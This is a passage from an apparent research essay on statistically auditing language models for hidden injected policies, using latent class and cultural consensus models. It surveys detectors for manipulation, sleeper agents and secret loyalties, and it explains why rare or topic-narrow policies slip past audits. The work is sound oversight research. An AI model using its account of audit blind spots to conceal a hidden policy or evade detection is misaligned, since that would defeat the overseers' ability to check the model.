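| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.67% (0.38) | 1.59% (0.56) |
| Estimated false-negative rate | 3.39% (0.69) | 3.12% (0.62) |
| False-negative rate in 362 culture-proven patients | 3.04% (0.90) | 3.31% (0.94) |

The last row is a check on the estimates made without an answer key. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture and counted how many each test missed. The estimates were within half a percentage point of the miss rates from those counts.

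This match is encouraging, but it checks only the rate of missed cases, not the rate of false positives. The 362 patients also came from the same sanatorium study as the second sample, so the two sets of figures may share patients. Hui and Walter say that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The tests here are both skin tests, so they could both miss a person whose skin reacts weakly. The match with the culture results suggests that this had little effect on the estimates here.

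The same data show that treating an imperfect test as the truth can badly distort error rates. If we treat the Mantoux test as the truth in the sanatorium, the Tine test appears to give false positives in 37 of 404 people, or 9.2%, about six times the latent class estimate. In the school district, it appears to miss 4 of 18 cases, or 22%, compared with a latent class estimate of 3.1%. Hui and Walter nearly eliminated the distortion by measuring false positives only where the disease is rare and false negatives only where it is common, which gave rates of 1.68% and 3.38%. To do the same for hidden policies, an auditor would need one group of models with almost no carriers and another in which almost every model is a carrier.

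Hui and Walter's equations also have a second solution that fits the counts equally well. In that solution, 97.3% of the school sample and 28.3% of the sanatorium sample have tuberculosis, and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by requiring the standard test's false positive and false negative rates to add up to less than 1.

That requirement is weak, which is useful for audits. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies a latent class model to repeated verdicts from one language model, contrasts it with the stronger requirement for majority voting, that each error rate is below one half. A test that catches 40% of carriers and clears 95% of other models meets only the weaker requirement. The majority verdict over many runs would miss most carriers, but a latent class model could still use the results.

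### Hui–Walter for machine-learning classifiers

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, applied the design to machine learning. They replaced the skin tests with classifiers and aimed to estimate a classifier's error rates on unlabelled data. They used two standard datasets so that they could hide the labels and later check the estimates against them.

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe 569 tumours, of which 212 were malignant. These data had no natural division into two populations, so Slote and Lee split the tumours into two groups with a clustering method. They trained two classifiers on different columns of the data, hoping to make their errors independent, and ran the analysis on 369 tumours held back from training. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For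 this task, Slote and Lee used women and men as the two populations and tested on 6,513 people.

| Data | Classifier | False-positive rate, estimated / true | False-negative rate, estimated / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.044 / 0.031 | 0.310 / 0.211 |
| Breast cancer | Support vector | 0.101 / 0.132 | 0.453 / 0.451 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.008 / 0.058 | 0.392 / 0.554 |
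| Adult | Random forest | 0.010 / 0.094 | 0.207 / 0.477 |

Slote and Lee's own figures show that their intervals missed some of the true values on both datasets, although they write that the intervals contained them. On the cancer data, the intervals contained all four error rates but missed both prevalences. They estimated one group's prevalence at 82% when it was 64%. On the Adult data, the intervals missed all four error rates, and the estimates made both classifiers look far better than they were. Such errors would be expected if the classifiers tended to fail on the same people. Training them on different columns doesn't prevent this, because someone with an unusual income for their circumstances may be hard to classify from any column. The classifiers may also have had different error rates for women and men, which would break another assumption.

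They also tried a streaming version, which recalculates the estimates as each new record arrives. They left out the first 250 steps because it was unstable, and report that the estimated error rates could still be off by a factor of about two.

Nobody appears to have built directly on this work since. Hanada and Futami used the same two-test, two-group design in October 2026 without citing Slote and Lee. They wanted to check whether a classifier's stated probabilities are right (for example, whether 80% of the cases it rates at 80% are positive) when the only labels come from fallible annotators. They form the two groups by splitting cases into low and high classifier scores. With three or more annotators, they can use the Dawid–Skene model instead.

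In one test on census income data with simulated annotators, the classifiers' probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting them to match the annotators' raw labels increased the error to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to match labels corrected for the estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8. The simulated annotators were designed to err independently, as the method assumes, so this result shows what the correction can do when that assumption holds.

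*Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam et al., 2025) relies less on agreement alone. It fits a mixture model to the scores of several classifiers, using a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Across healthcare, content moderation, molecular property prediction and text classification, its performance estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labelled cases alone. An auditor could try something similar by adding a few models with planted policies to the suspected ones.

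## Language models as subjects and language models as raters

In the invented example, the language models took the place of patients and the audit tests that of diagnostic tests. An auditor can instead treat the models as the diagnostic tests. Each prompt is then a patient, each model's reply is a test result, and the error rates belong to the models. A model with the hidden policy should stand out by its unusual error rates.

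| In medicine | Models as subjects | Models as raters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A language model | A prompt |
| Test | An audit test | A language model |
| Test result | Positive or negative for the policy | The kind of reply, such as answering or declining |
| Latent class | Carrier or non-carrier | The kind of reply the prompt calls for, judging by how the models agree |
| Prevalence | Share of models that are carriers | Share of prompts in one of the classes |
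| Error rates | Each audit test's sensitivity and specificity | Each model's error matrix |
| Sign of a carrier | A high posterior probability | An unusual error matrix |

An auditor who treats the models as subjects can estimate the probability that a particular model is a carrier, which is the quantity they want, but has few models to study. If the models are raters instead, the auditor can collect as much data as they like, but the latent class is then a property of the prompts and is indirectly connected to any policy.

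### Too few carriers

Suppose an auditor has 40 models and 10% of them carry the policy. The estimate of sensitivity then depends on four models. Even if the auditor knew which four, the estimate for a test with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would have a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 4) = 0.20

A test with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would catch all four carriers 41% of the time and two or fewer 18% of the time, so its estimated sensitivity could easily be 1.00, or 0.50 or lower. Specificity is easier to estimate because it depends on the 36 non-carriers. For a true specificity of 0.95, the standard error is 0.036.

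Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 models that carry the policy. If 10% of models carry it, that means testing about 2,460 models, assuming each is correctly labelled. A latent class model needs a larger sample because it also has to infer the labels.

Sample size calculations for medical studies without a gold standard are similarly discouraging. *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* (Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, 2010) calculates how many patients are needed to estimate a new test's sensitivity with a 95% interval that is 0.1 wide on average. It assumes that the prevalence is unknown and that researchers already have a fair idea of the other tests' error rates. With two established tests, the study needed 2,120 patients if all three tests were independent, and nearly 10,000 if the two established tests were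 correlated. With only one established test, 100,000 patients were enough in only one of the paper's scenarios.

The required sample size fell to 416 patients when about 70% of them had the disease, because only people with the disease provide information about sensitivity. Dendukuri and colleagues therefore advise choosing a group whose prevalence is well known. When an auditor looks for a rare policy in commercial models, few of the models carry it and the auditor does not know how many. A group of models with planted policies would be more suitable.

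### When the policy is rare

When few models are carriers, positive results are unreliable even if the auditor knows the test's error rates exactly. Suppose 5% of models are carriers and a test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 carriers and about 48 of the 950 non-carriers, so only 46% of the flagged models would be carriers. Negative results would be much more reliable, since only about 1% of the models that passed would be carriers.

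For 90% of positive results to be correct, the auditor would need to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to just under 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the auditor would have to run the test on about 640 models known to be clean without a single false alarm.

A second test would solve this with fewer resources. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both tests has a 93% chance of being a carrier. If the errors are not independent, most of the benefit could disappear.

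### What is known about real audit tests

The latent class model can estimate error rates, but it helps to know roughly what they should be beforehand. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how well judge models recognise what they call hidden intentions, such as covert advertising, strategic vagueness or political slant. They set up two small models to produce manipulative replies on certain topics and ordinary replies otherwise, and generated 4,000 replies, half of them manipulative, in ten categories. They told the judge which kind of manipulation to look for in one condition and gave it only a general description of manipulation in the other.

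They then asked how precision, the share of flagged replies that really are manipulative, depends on prevalence. Precision is the posterior probability that a reply is manipulative after a single positive test. The last two columns below show precision calculated from the judges' average error rates.

| Judge | Told what to look for | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 5% prevalence |
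|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.19 | 0.20 | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.10 | 0.27 | 88% | 28% |
| o3 | No | 0.03 | 0.52 | 94% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 0.66 | 0.02 | 60% | 7% |

When the judges had no specific description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the ordinary ones. All of these judges are now old, and current models may do better, but GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1. Given all ten descriptions at once, GPT-4.1 missed only 9% of manipulative replies but still flagged 29% of ordinary ones.

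Srivastav and colleagues conclude that false alarms will overwhelm auditors unless the false-positive rate is vanishingly small. This is right for single replies, but an auditor assessing a whole model can pool many replies. Suppose a policy affects 5% of a carrier's replies and the judge is GPT-4.1, told what to look for. Out of 1,000 replies from each model, the judge would flag about 100 from a clean model and about 139 from the carrier. Chance would typically change the clean model's count by only 9 or 10, so the difference would be clear even though most of the flags were wrong.

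Pooling replies only works if the judge raises false alarms at the same rate for every clean model. If an unusual writing style raised that rate from 10% to 14% for one of them, that model would look just like the carrier, no matter how many replies the auditor collected. The auditor needs to know how often clean models are mistaken for carriers, and the false-positive rate for replies doesn't determine that.

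AuditBench comes closer because its subjects are whole models. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent interview each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent was told to identify it, so these figures resemble sensitivities and do not measure the false-alarm rate.

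Detection rates also varied widely between policies, which the averages don't show. By chatting alone, the agent identified "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs but "Defer To Users" in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated auditing program called Petri, it identified "Animal Welfare" in 37 runs and "Defer To Users" in 41. An auditor should therefore estimate error rates separately for each suspected policy, because a latent class model that lumped all hidden policies together would average over carriers that are easy to catch and others that are nearly impossible to catch.

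Some published detectors have low error rates that don't apply to this problem. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, but the evaluation used replies from one model with a known backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how often the detector would flag other companies' clean models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits that only questioned the models detected nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the models favoured, and even then they detected little.

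Sensitivity is likely to be low when a policy rarely affects replies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a planted behaviour connected to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the behaviour. Anthropic expected its covert safeguard on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor would need to send about 10,000 ordinary questions for a 95% chance of triggering a policy that rare at least once, and might not recognise the affected reply.

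### Models as raters

The shortage of data disappears when the prompts are the subjects. Suppose the same 40 models answer 500 prompts and the auditor records whether each reply answers the question or declines. That gives 20,000 labels. The Dawid–Skene model sorts the prompts into two classes and estimates an error matrix for each language model. If 400 of the prompts belong to the class that models usually answer, and a model declines 5% of those, the standard error of that 5% is about one percentage point. The auditor can easily add more prompts to reduce it further.

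Researchers already use language models as raters in this way, mostly to label data. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language models' verdicts on how programmers had used AI, starting the estimation from 400 human labels. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) estimates an error matrix for each of several classifiers to find the best one, but it fits the matrices to true labels that it requests one at a time. Both methods need some correct answers, which an auditor lacks on contested topics.

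Without correct answers, a prompt's class is whatever best explains the pattern of agreement, which will often be what most models tend to do. If most of the 40 models were carriers, the frank ones would probably look unusual, as they would with peer deviation scores.

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each prompt belongs to exactly one class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the model to safety ratings on which people disagree and found that its labels diverged from the actual distribution of ratings. When disagreement reflects different values, a method that treats it as error will discard what the auditor wanted to study, although the divergence does not show that the distribution was right.

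Evasiveness is also a matter of degree, and forcing it into two or three classes loses information. *AGORA* (2026) proposes a different way to combine language-model judges and proves that, when the quality being judged is continuous, part of the Dawid–Skene model's disadvantage remains no matter how many items the judges rate.

### Policies that affect only some prompts

A Dawid–Skene error matrix has one set of error rates for all the prompts in a class. An injected policy usually applies to particular topics, so a model that carries one will have one error rate on those topics and another everywhere else.

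Suppose 20 of the 400 prompts that models usually answer concern the policy's topic. A clean model declines 5% of all 400, or 20 prompts. A carrier declines 5% of the other 380 and 60% of the 20, or 19 + 12 = 31 prompts. Its estimated error rate is therefore 7.75% instead of 5%. Clean models could easily differ in caution by more than these 2.75 percentage points, so the carrier's error matrix might not look unusual.

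An auditor who already suspects the topic can restrict the prompts to it and compare decline rates of 60% and 5%. An auditor who does not know the topic can use the agreement between carriers as a clue. If two carriers each declined a random 7.75% of the 400 prompts, they would both decline the same prompt only two or three times. Because both respond to the same topic, they would instead do so about eight times. The standard Dawid–Skene model cannot represent this extra agreement, because it assumes that the class of the prompt explains all the agreement and has no second answer key for the carriers to follow.

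### Cultural consensus theory with one answer key

Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to analyze interviews about a culture when the researcher knows neither the right answers nor which informants are well informed. The theory, described in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), estimates both from how often the informants agree. The "correct" answer is the one the culture holds to be correct, so the question of which diseases need a hot remedy can have a correct answer whether or not hot remedies work.

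The theory assumes that all informants share one answer key and that they answer independently, given that key. It also assumes that each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question, which implies that the questions are equally difficult.

Informant i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options. Two informants can match because both know the answer or because at least one of them guesses and happens to match the other. Adding up the possibilities gives

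probability of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

If Mᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which the two informants gave the same answer, then

DᵢDⱼ ≈ (L·Mᵢⱼ − 1) / (L − 1)

One pair of informants gives only one equation, which is not enough to separate Dᵢ from Dⱼ, but three informants give three pairs and therefore three equations. For true-or-false questions, this is a Dawid–Skene model in which each rater's accuracy is the same on both classes.

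Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Three of the students, A, B and C, serve as an example. A and B gave the same answer to 27 of the 40 questions, A and C to 25, and B and C to 34. Corrected for guessing, these agreements become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. A's estimated competence is then √(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70) = 0.35, and the same calculation gives 0.99 for B and 0.71 for C. Their competences according to the real answer key were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. Three students are too few for precise estimates, but the method correctly identified A as the weakest.

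With all 41 students, the estimated competences had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question but one. It wrongly gave the star of *Spartacus* as Burton because most students believed this. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that they can never fully guard against such errors.

### Checking for a shared key

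The method is appropriate only if a shared answer key exists. To check this, Romney and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues of the table of corrected matches, which measure how much of the agreement each separate pattern accounts for. With a single key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should be positively related to the first pattern. In the student data, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

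Data from Guatemala passed the check on one question and failed it on another. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people were negatively related to the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine. This is useful to an auditor because, if models simply disagree about a political question, the method can show that there is no common answer key to measure them against.

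Passing this check doesn't show that language-model informants reached their answers independently. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) treated four personas of the same model as four informants from one country, and counted a ratio above 3 between the first two eigenvalues as evidence of a single culture. For each of two models, the personas passed for all 20 countries, with median ratios of about 22 and 23. High ratios were to be expected, since in each case the same model wrote all four personas' answers.

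Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to ten language models, using questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer for people in ten countries and compared its answers with those of real respondents. On attitudes to science and technology, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions, but the models agreed with one another more strongly than the people agreed with one another. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that high competence here means agreement with the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. In an audit, high competence would likewise show that a model is typical, and a typical model might carry the hidden policy.

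The one-key theory is particularly unsuited to carriers. Romney and colleagues say that it is not robust to informants who "know" incorrect answers rather than guessing, and a carrier that systematically gives the policy's answer is such an informant.

### Several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow groups of informants to have different answer keys. *Cultural consensus theory for multiple consensus truths* (Anders and Batchelder, 2012) introduced this for yes-or-no questions. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2013) extended it to answers on an ordered scale, such as a rating of evasiveness, and *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) extended it to continuous answers.

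In the continuous version, each informant follows exactly one key, and no key has to be the true one. Informants differ in how closely they follow their key. Questions can vary in difficulty, which relaxes one of the original assumptions. Anders and colleagues give the example of members of opposing political parties answering the same policy questions. Their method estimates each party's consensus separately, whereas a method that assumed a single truth would average the two parties' answers.

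Giving each group of models its own answer key suits injected policies well. The carriers' key can match everyone else's on most prompts and differ only on the policy's topic, so the method does not have to treat the policy as a constant error rate. If the method recovers both keys, comparing them would also show which prompts the policy affects.

The number of keys leaves a trace in the correlations between informants. If Tᵢ is the key that informant i follows, then

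correlation of i and j = (correlation of i with Tᵢ) × (correlation of j with Tⱼ) × (correlation of Tᵢ with Tⱼ)

When both follow the same key, the last term is 1. When they follow different keys, it is lower, and the extra disagreement produces a second large eigenvalue. Anders and colleagues plot the eigenvalues in order and look for a sharp drop. Three large eigenvalues before the drop suggest three keys. The analyst then fits the model with that number of keys and checks whether data simulated from it reproduce the observed pattern.

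A small group of carriers would be easy to overlook. Suppose 36 models follow one key and 4 carriers follow another, each key is evenly split between yes and no, and each model's replies have a correlation of 0.8 with its own key. The expected eigenvalues, ignoring sampling noise, are as follows.

| Share of prompts on which the keys differ | Correlation between a carrier and a non-carrier | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
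|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 23.0 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 23.7 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 25.2 | 0.4 | 56 |

All three cases comfortably pass the single-culture check, including the one where the two keys are unrelated. An auditor should therefore look at whether the second eigenvalue stands out from the ones after it, and ignore the ratio. If the policy affects 5% of the prompts, the auditor might need a lot of prompts to be sure.

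A lone carrier would be even harder to find this way, because there are no other carriers whose answers could match its own. It would probably look like a model that follows the common key slightly less closely than the others.

Finding a second group of models wouldn't establish that they carry an injected policy, since similar training data or a shared origin could also produce a separate key. The method doesn't identify which key comes from the policy, so the auditor has to read the prompts on which the keys differ and decide which one does.

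Other methods can find such groups. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) also treats informants as a mixture of groups with different beliefs. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) likewise allow for several "ground truths", but argue that standard cultural consensus theory is unworkable in modern applications.

### Choosing between the designs

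Determining whether a particular model is a carrier requires the design that treats models as subjects. This design needs audit tests that already target a specific policy, and preferably outside information about the tests' error rates, because 40 models will provide little information about those rates.

The design with models as raters is better for exploration. With one answer key, it can show which models depart from the consensus and in which direction, much as peer deviation scores do, but it gives more weight to the more reliable models. With several keys, the auditor can look for models that depart from the consensus in the same way, even without knowing the topic in advance.

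An auditor could analyze models first as raters and then as subjects. If a model falls into a suspicious group in the first analysis, the auditor could count that as one positive audit test in the second, alongside tests that work differently. The auditor would need to use different prompts for the grouping and the other tests, or the same odd replies could count twice.

No published study appears to have applied either design to language models with injected policies. Recent work on latent class models without a gold standard, such as the simulations in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025), still concerns diagnostic tests. The closest language-model study, by Pothugunta and Lalor, measures cultural differences that nobody is known to have planted.

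## When the data can determine the error rates

Both designs estimate error rates from agreement, but sometimes several sets of error rates fit the pattern of agreement equally well. The error rates are then not identifiable, and testing a million models instead of 40 would only give a more precise estimate of the share of models that show each pattern.

### Counting unknowns

Suppose an auditor runs R tests, each positive or negative, on models from S populations. Each population has 2ᴿ possible patterns of results. The shares of models showing each pattern add up to 1, so only 2ᴿ − 1 of them are independent, which gives (2ᴿ − 1)S independent shares across all populations. If each test has the same error rates in every population, the auditor has to estimate 2R error rates and S prevalences. This requires (2ᴿ − 1)S to be at least 2R + S.

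| Tests | Populations | Numbers in the data | Unknowns | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Just |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Just |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | Yes |

One test is never enough, because each extra population adds one number and one unknown, so the count always stays two short.

Dropping test C from the invented example of 2,500 models shows the problem with using only two tests in one population. Tests A and B are both positive for 290 models, only A is positive for 210, only B for 260, and neither for 1,740. Each row of the following table reproduces those four counts exactly.

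| Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| 20% (the true values) | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| 38% | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 1.00 |

In the top row neither test misses a carrier, and in the bottom row neither raises a false alarm. Every prevalence between those two rows also fits the counts, if we assume that both tests flag carriers more often than other models. The counts rule out a prevalence of 5% or 50%, but they cannot narrow the range further.

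A second population solves this only if the error rates are the same in both. If they can differ, Hui and Walter count (2R + 1)S unknowns for R tests and S populations. With two tests, each population adds five unknowns but only three numbers to estimate them from, so adding populations never supplies enough data.

### Solving for three tests

With three tests in one population, a short calculation gives the seven unknowns from the seven numbers. Let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. This equals the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so it measures how much more often the test flags carriers than non-carriers. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test whose results are unrelated to whether a model carries the policy.

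If a test has false-positive rate f and the prevalence is p, it flags a share f + pJ of all models. It flags carriers more often than that average, by (1 − p)J, and non-carriers less often, by pJ. The covariance of two tests is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. Because the tests err independently within each class, the average product is (1 − p)²JᵢJⱼ among carriers and p²JᵢJⱼ among non-carriers. Weighting these by the size of each class gives

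Cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)²JᵢJⱼ + (1 − p)p²JᵢJⱼ = p(1 − p)JᵢJⱼ

The same reasoning gives the third central moment, which is the average product of all three deviations:

T = p(1 − p)³J₁J₂J₃ − (1 − p)p³J₁J₂J₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)J₁J₂J₃

The sign of T depends on which class is larger. When carriers are rare, a few models are far above average on every test and the rest are slightly below, so T is positive.

In the invented example, with A, B and C as tests 1, 2 and 3, the covariances calculated earlier are C₁₂ = 0.072, C₁₃ = 0.060 and C₂₃ = 0.048. The share of models flagged by all three tests is 6.76%. The averages and covariances account for 4.60 percentage points of that, and T is the remainder, 0.0216. The auditor can now work back from these values to the tests' error rates.

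1. Divide T² by C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃, which gives 2.25. The Js cancel, so this equals (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)], which is the same as 1 / [p(1 − p)] − 4.
2. Therefore p(1 − p) = 1 / 6.25 = 0.16, and p is either 0.20 or 0.80. If the tests flag carriers more often than non-carriers, a positive T means that carriers are the minority, so p = 0.20.
3. J₁ = √[C₁₂C₁₃ / (0.16 × C₂₃)] = √0.5625 = 0.75. Then J₂ = 0.072 / (0.16 × 0.75) = 0.60 and J₃ = 0.060 / (0.16 × 0.75) = 0.50.
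4. Test A flags 20% of models, so its false-positive rate is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.05 and its sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80. The same step gives 0.10 and 0.70 for B, and 0.10 and 0.60 for C.

These are the true values. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies the same equations to three language-model judges that grade AI agents, and notes that two judges are generally not enough.

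With more than three tests, there are more covariances than the auditor needs, and it makes sense to use them all. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) arranges them in a table where each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Those numbers are proportional to the Js, so they rank the classifiers from best to worst without any correct answers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) adds the third moments to recover the prevalence and each classifier's sensitivity and specificity. It proves that the error in the estimated prevalence shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items, the same rate as with true labels.

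### Why counting is not enough

An auditor might want three classes: carriers that refuse to answer, carriers that answer with a slant, and non-carriers. With four tests, each class has four unknown rates, and the class sizes add two more unknowns, for a total of 14. Four tests supply 15 numbers, which appears to be one more than needed.

The parameters are still not identifiable. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) describe this example, which comes from Leo Goodman's 1974 work, in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*. As the 14 parameters vary, the distributions they produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data. Counting the 15 numbers does not reveal that some of them are redundant. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, write that people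 commonly believe that having enough numbers makes a model identifiable, although Goodman showed long ago that this is false.

Joseph Kruskal proved a condition that does guarantee identifiability with three tests. For each test, write a table with a row for each class and a column for each possible result. For test A the carriers' row is (0.80, 0.20) and the non-carriers' row is (0.05, 0.95). The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If r is the number of classes and every class has some members, the parameters are identifiable, apart from the names of the classes, when

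I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two classes, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A two-way test has rank 2 if its rows differ (J is not 0) and rank 1 if they are the same, so three informative tests just meet the condition. If one of them is uninformative, the total is 5, and the auditor has only two useful tests in one population.

Allman and colleagues extended this to more tests by combining them into three groups and treating each group as a single test with more possible results. Two two-way tests, for example, make one four-way test. If the groups have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible results, the condition becomes

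min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

For two-way tests, the best grouping meets this condition whenever the number of tests is at least 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

| Classes | Two-way tests needed | Grouping | Left side of the condition | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 10 |

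In every row, one test fewer is not enough to determine the error rates. Two tests with two classes and four tests with four classes give too few numbers, and four tests with three classes is Goodman's example. An auditor can also use tests with more than two possible results. If each test classifies a model's behaviour as frank, evasive or refusing, three tests are enough for three classes, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 is more than the required 8.

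This requirement is easy to meet when the models are the raters, because 40 language models count as 40 tests of each prompt. It is harder to ensure that the models' errors are independent and to determine which class is which.

The extended result guarantees *generic* identifiability, which is weaker than strict identifiability. Strict identifiability means that no two sets of parameters produce the same distribution. Generic identifiability allows exceptions, such as a test with a J of exactly 0, as long as they form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be among them. Earlier results were often only local. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) describes conditions that McHugh published in 1956 for binary responses, which ensure that no nearby parameters fit equally well, though distant ones still might.

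Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability, which allows exceptions only on a set of parameter values with measure zero, is usually sufficient for data analysis. An audit is unlikely to have parameters exactly at an exception. It is more likely to have parameters close to one, which can be almost as troublesome in a sample of realistic size. Allman and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the number of classes, which an auditor looking for unknown policies does not.

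### Close to failure

The data can barely determine the error rates when the tests are only slightly better than chance. The covariances contain the product of two Js and the third moment contains the product of three, so all of them are small when the tests are weak. Suppose the prevalence is still 20% but each test has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.90, which gives a J of 0.20. The third moment falls from 0.0216 to 0.0008. With 2,500 models its standard error is about 0.0011, which is larger than the moment itself, so the auditor could not tell whether carriers were the minority.

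A small audit has the same problem even with good tests. With the original three tests and 40 models, the standard error of the third moment would be about 0.018, nearly as large as the moment itself.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* shows the effect of J on real verdicts. Seven language models repeatedly judged, under several prompts, whether answers agreed with a reference answer. Without using the human labels, a latent class model then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The latent class model ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 96% of the time when J was above 0.8, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when J was below 0.2. J was zero or negative in half of the settings with J below 0.2.

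A very rare class has a similar effect, because every covariance contains the factor p(1 − p). The effect is largest on the estimates of sensitivity. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, analysed four chlamydia tests on about 3,550 patients, over 85% of whom tested negative on all four. For one test, the 95% interval was 0.963 to 0.975 for specificity and 0.83 to 0.90 for sensitivity.

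With two tests in two populations, the error rates are hard to estimate if the prevalences are too similar. The share of models that a test flags differs between the populations by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the difference in prevalence. Hui and Walter's formulas for the error rates divide by that difference in flagged shares, so they are undefined when it is zero. Otherwise, an auditor could estimate the error rates from a single population by randomly splitting it in two.

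The prevalences have to differ by quite a lot. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, calculated the errors for 2,000 people and two fairly good tests, with an average prevalence of 30%. The typical error in the estimated average prevalence was about 12 percentage points when the prevalences were 25% and 35%, and about half that when they were 20% and 40%. In these examples, similar prevalences tended to harm the estimates more than moderate correlation between the tests' errors did.

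### Two populations of language models

An auditor could divide language models into two populations, those hosted by their makers and those hosted by third parties such as Amazon. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit suggests that the prevalences might differ, since it included two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and only the one hosted by DeepSeek stood out on China-related questions. The auditor could also divide models by the maker's country, or by whether they were released before or after a new regulation. The division must not depend on the test results themselves, because the groups' error rates would then differ by construction.

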